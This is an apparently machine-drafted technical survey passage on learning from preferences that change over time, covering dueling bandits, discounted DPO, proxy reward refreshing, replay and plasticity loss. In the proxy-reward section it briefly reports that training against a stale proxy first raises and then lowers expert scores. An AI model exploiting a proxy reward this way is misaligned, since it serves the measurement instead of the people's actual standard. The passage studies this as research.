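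Tuning the share or the step size cannot fix this, because each setting affects the response to both kinds of change at once. The team can instead keep the steps short by default and lengthen them only after approving a revision. It should also keep a copy of the system from before the last clean check of the judge, because a fast learner can adopt a new standard long before an anchor alarm goes off.

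## Applying the guarantees to preference labels and language models

The best bounds for tracking a moving standard assume the learner sees the slope of the loss. A judge who only picks the better of two answers doesn't show whether the winner was excellent or only slightly less bad than the loser, and gives no information about answers the system did not write.

*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback. A learner that sees scores for two similar policies in the same round can subtract them and estimate the slope. With one score per round, the estimate is much noisier. A comparison indicates only which policy is better, sometimes wrongly, so a lead of 0.02 and a lead of 0.5 can produce the same verdict.

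### Choosing among K options

The simplest model of learning from comparisons is the dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks two of K options, such as K system prompts, and finds out which one the judge preferred. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the judge's preferences change over time. P_t(i, j) is the probability that the judge prefers i to j in round t. If b is the best option in that round, picking i and j gives a regret of

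½(P_t(b, i) + P_t(b, j) − 1)

If b would beat i 70% of the time and j 60% of the time, the regret is 0.15. Comparing b with itself has a regret of 0 but gives the learner no information.

Their algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method. Each copy picks one option and counts a win as a reward. If a copy picks an option only 5% of the time, it counts a win as 1/0.05, or 20, to make up for the rounds when it didn't try that option. This keeps the estimates roughly right on average but makes them very noisy. As in Fixed Share, each copy also returns a little weight to every option after each round.

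If the team knows S in advance, dynamic regret is of order √(SKT), where S is, strictly speaking, the number of switches plus one. If it knows V, defined here as the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any preference probability, regret is of order V^(1/3)K^(1/3)T^(2/3). With K = 10, T = 100,000 and S = V = 5, these bounds are about 2,236 and 7,937, ignoring constants and logarithms. If S is unknown, the first bound rises to S√(KT), or 5,000.

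The bounds include a factor of ln(KT/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 0.05 the factor is about 17, which increases 2,236 to about 38,000. The worst possible regret is 50,000, so the bounds are better for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size.

Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. In their proof, a hidden winner beats every other option slightly more than half the time, and a decoy beats everything except the winner by the same margin. The winner changes at each switch, so the learner has to search all the options again. *ANACONDA* (2022) does not need to know the amount of drift, and its regret bound depends on how often the winning option changes, so the bound does not rise when the judge only reorders the losing options.

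### Which shifts have to be paid for

A change of winner may matter little if the old winner is still almost as good. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) therefore counts only significant shifts. An option's shortfall in one round is the current winner's chance of beating it, minus one half. An option fails when its total shortfall over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn), and a significant shift occurs once every option has failed since the last significant shift. With K = 10 options, one that loses to the winner 60% of the time fails after 1,000 rounds, and one that loses 55% of the time fails after 4,000.

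Their algorithm achieves regret of order √(K(L + 1)T), up to a factor of log³T, without needing to know L, the number of significant shifts. That factor is about 1,500 for 100,000 rounds, so the bound is uninformative for runs of that length.

The result requires the judge to meet two conditions in every round. First, the options must have an order in which an option's lead over a distant rival is at least as large as its lead over a nearer one. Second, the lead over the distant rival must be no larger than the sum of the leads in between. Any judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions.

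Without them, a learner can fail even if there are no significant shifts. In one of Suk and Agarwal's examples, a coin toss in every round decides which of two standards the judge applies to three options. Option 1 always beats option 3 under one standard and always loses to it under the other, while option 2 is nearly level with both. Option 2 is therefore a safe choice throughout. But averaged over the coin tosses, every comparison is 50–50, so the learner can't tell which option is safe. In the worst case its regret is at least T/8, or 12,500 over 100,000 rounds.

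Two raters with opposite tastes who take turns at random would produce similar data. If the team records which rater gave each verdict, the learner can detect that options 1 and 3 each lose badly with one rater, and choose option 2.

A group's preferences may also produce no overall winner, for example if most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. The learner can then use the Borda score, which is an option's average chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. In the running example, Saha and Gupta's bound for changing Borda scores is about 19,300, again without constants and logarithms. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves this bound to the optimal rate.

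### Estimating a slope from comparisons

The methods for K options don't apply directly to settings that can vary continuously, such as how much a system's reward weighs brevity against detail. Lu and colleagues handle these by turning each comparison into an estimate of the slope:

1. A standard algorithm, such as an improved version of Ader, proposes a policy w, given by a list of d numbers.
2. The learner draws a random direction U of length 1 and asks the judge to compare two nearby policies, w + δU and w − δU.
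3. The verdict o is 1 if the judge prefers the first policy and −1 otherwise.
4. The learner passes −(d/(2γδ))oU to the algorithm as if it were the slope.

The number γ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts respond to a small difference in loss, and is ½ in the Bradley-Terry model. The estimate points away from the policy the judge preferred, so a downhill step moves towards that policy.

A small δ gives less biased estimates, but they are larger and noisier. With d = 10, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the estimate always has length 200, even if the true slope never exceeds 1. The δ that best balances bias and noise gives dynamic regret of order T^(3/4)√(1 + P/D), and the learner doesn't need to know P. For T = 10,000, P = 3 and D = 1, this is 2,000, compared with 200 when the learner sees the slope.

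The proof assumes convex losses with bounded slopes and a known, constant γ. Fatigue could violate the last assumption by making verdicts more random. If γ falls to half the assumed value, the estimates are on average half as large as they should be, and the learner follows the judge more slowly. The losses must also be fixed before the learner makes its random choices, so the result does not cover a judge whose taste changes in response to the system. The noise grows with d, so the method is better suited to tuning a few settings than all the weights of a language model.

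### Discounting old comparisons

Developers often train language models on comparisons they have already collected. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does this without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) as the reward for answer a, where π(a) is the probability that the model gives a, π_ref(a) is the probability under the model before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. DPO then fits these rewards to the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model.

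Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to judges whose preferences change. Their method, non-stationary DPO, works as follows:

1. Each comparison has a time t, and the Bradley-Terry reward r_t(a) may differ from one time to another.
2. The target is the reward at the current time T.
3. As in DPO, the model's own probabilities stand in for that reward. For a comparison in which the judge preferred a to b, the difference in reward is h = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)).
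4. Training minimises −Σ λ^(T−t−1) log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) is the predicted probability of the judge's verdict. The discount λ lies between 0 and 1, so older comparisons count for less. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO.

The judge in the earlier example prefers a to b 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 10% in the second. With 100 time steps and λ = 0.95, the second half has 93% of the total weight. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly predicts that the judge prefers a 16% of the time, while ordinary DPO predicts 50%. If the judge changed with only 20 steps left, the weighted fit predicts 38% and ordinary DPO predicts 74%, so ordinary DPO still ranks a above b even though the judge now prefers b.

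Discounting also makes the fit less precise. If the judge never changes, fitting to 100 steps discounted at 0.95 is about as precise as fitting to 39 undiscounted steps.

### What the guarantee and the tests cover

Son and colleagues' guarantee covers log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of d fixed features determines each answer's probability. It needs comparisons from every time step and a known limit B on how far the best weights move in total. The analysis sets λ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). In a synthetic test with T = 100 steps and d = 8, the best weights moved a total of about 3.1, so the formula gives about 0.94. Final accuracy was stable for any λ from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests the exact choice mattered little there.

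The bound is of order dB^(1/2)n^(−1/4) for n comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The usual methods for a fixed standard need only four times as much. The bounded quantity, which Son and colleagues call regret, is how far one finished policy falls short of the best policy under the latest standard. Unlike dynamic regret, it leaves out losses during training.

They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three datasets with simulated drift. In one, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. With discounting, the model predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, the labels switched from one AI reward model to a second. Discounting helped by up to 20 percentage points, and it helped more when the switch came late and reversed many labels.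 When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

In the third dataset, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and Son and colleagues set λ using the known date of the change. A team that knows the date could instead discard the older comparisons. They tested such a cut-off only on synthetic data, where it eventually did about as well as discounting but took more training steps, so it is unclear whether discounting beats a cut-off for language models. The tests also measured only how well the model ranked existing answers, not whether it wrote better ones.

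Another option is to tell the model when each judgement was made. Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt, but this barely improved on ordinary DPO, possibly because the test date was later than any date in the training data and the model had to extrapolate. Labelling comparisons by rubric version might work better, because the current version would already appear in the training data, but Son and colleagues did not test this.

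New preference labels may also have little effect on some behaviour. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on value-laden topics during training with three methods, including DPO, on two popular datasets. The stances hardly changed from those the models had acquired in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. A team that revises its standard may therefore need new example answers as well as new comparisons.

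### Re-labelling and replay

Discounting reduces the weight of every old comparison, including those on which the old and new standards agree. Re-labelling only the affected comparisons avoids this. If a revised rubric affects 15% of 20,000 stored comparisons, the team can collect 3,000 new verdicts and keep the other 17,000 at full weight. An AI judge could find the affected comparisons by applying both rubrics, and people could check a sample, including some that it marked as unaffected.

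Old comparisons can become less useful even when the standard stays the same, because they concern outputs that the system no longer produces. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers trained preference models on successive batches of comparisons. Models trained on earlier batches predicted later ones with about 55–60% accuracy for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers had deliberately kept their guidelines nearly constant, so changed instructions are unlikely to explain much of the low accuracy. Re-labelling the old outputs would not have solved the problem, because the developers needed comparisons of new ones.

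Replay, which mixes stored data into later training, helps a model keep what it has learned, but it can reteach the old standard if the standard has changed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes this as a conflict between preferences that requires deciding which ones to keep. Two of the methods it covers, CPPO and COPR, adjust how much weight old preferences get, while LifeAlign stores older preference patterns in a longer-term memory. When a rubric is revised, a simple rule is to replay only comparisons that are still correct under the new version.

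*RAIE* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, notes that replay also takes extra storage and computing, and can make training less stable as updates accumulate. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that mixing stored data with the current model's outputs and periodically restoring the network's ability to learn improved several preference-training methods.

### Refreshing a proxy reward

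When expert verdicts are expensive, developers train against a proxy reward model that imitates the expert and is cheaper to use. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how to keep such a proxy up to date. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research. Stronger Claude models served as the expert, and each small model was also the starting point for its own proxy.

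Training against an unchanged proxy raised the expert's scores at first and then lowered them. Ye and Benton therefore paused training at intervals, collected the expert's written feedback on fresh outputs, updated the proxy and continued. To update the proxy, they either wrote a new rubric into its prompt or fine-tuned it on the expert's feedback. The table compares each method with training directly on expert scores, showing what fraction of the improvement it achieved and how many times fewer expert verdicts it needed.

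| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through a rubric | 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | 80%, 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped mainly the first time. Fine-tuning worked better, but even the lightest version needed 3,000 expert verdicts to start and 1,500 for each update. Written feedback also mattered, since a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of every update. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

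The expert's standard stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a proxy can become outdated just because the system's outputs change. The same procedure could follow a revised standard if it used earlier expert verdicts differently. Ye and Benton stored those verdicts and reused them to choose new rubrics, but after a revision the old verdicts would favour a proxy that matches the old standard.

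They also propose a way to check a proxy before training on it. For several answers to the same prompt, the team calculates how far each answer scores above or below the group's average, first with the expert's scores and then with the proxy's, and correlates the two sets of results. A positive correlation means that a small training step on the proxy should also raise the expert's score. A clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 expert verdicts. The correlation is a useful warning sign but doesn't guarantee improvement, because in some runs the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive.

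### From convex losses to neural networks

The bounds assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano chose the best learnable model as the comparator. He also argued that any good alignment method must explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and he said he would change his mind if new evidence did not fit it.

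Updating in batches also departs from the theory. If one policy produces b outputs before each update, the b rounds act as one large round, and the worst-case rate for a fixed standard rises from √T to √(bT). For T = 100,000 and b = 1,000, that is a rise from about 316 to 10,000. The increase is usually smaller in practice because batches also average out noise. But if the judge changes just after an update, the system produces a whole batch under the old standard.

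A more serious difficulty is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time gets worse at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard methods, trained on one task after another, eventually learned no better than a shallow network. This weakens Christiano's comparison, because the best policy the network can still learn also gets worse, so its regret against that policy can stay low while it falls further behind the judge.

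Larger models seem to lose plasticity later than smaller ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned more slowly, though the effect was fairly small. Doubling the parameters delayed the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Three smaller models also lost plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant, so a steady standard doesn't prevent the problem.

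Their formula predicts an onset at about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. A loop that trained on 5 billion tokens every five hours would reach that in about a year, not counting the model's original training. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from much smaller models, and from text prediction to preference learning.

Liu and Mou (2026) found in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that sudden changes do more harm than gradual ones. When a small network had to learn new random labels for the same images, its accuracy fell from perfect to chance level after 50 abrupt changes. When they made each change in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They found a similar pattern in a small language model when they gradually replaced old examples with new ones.

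A team could introduce a new judge in the same way, by raising its share of the training groups from 0 to 100% over several updates while using only one judge per group. The system would follow the old standard for longer, and the benefit may be small because most revisions reverse far fewer verdicts than random relabelling does.

Researchers disagree about why networks lose plasticity, so their remedies differ. Some methods reset inactive units in the network, while others limit the growth of its weights or add noise to them. In Liu and Mou's language tests, resetting units and a simple penalty on large weights did not help much, but adding noise while shrinking the weights did. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that before a network fails to learn a new task, its loss becomes flat in most directions, which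 leaves gradient descent little slope to follow. In their tests, networks kept their plasticity when trained with two penalties, one on large weights and one that keeps internal features varied. *SingularClip* (2026), which offers another remedy for the same collapse, cites work in which moving targets reduced a network's capacity to learn and keeping its outputs close to their initial values helped. The penalty in DPO for moving away from an earlier model might have a similar effect.

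The Vietnamese test suggests a check for preference training. Every few weeks, the team trains a copy of its current system on a fixed set of comparisons labeled by an unfamiliar criterion, records how quickly the copy learns it, and discards the copy. If later copies learn more slowly, the team can return to an earlier version of the system and retrain it on comparisons that are still valid.
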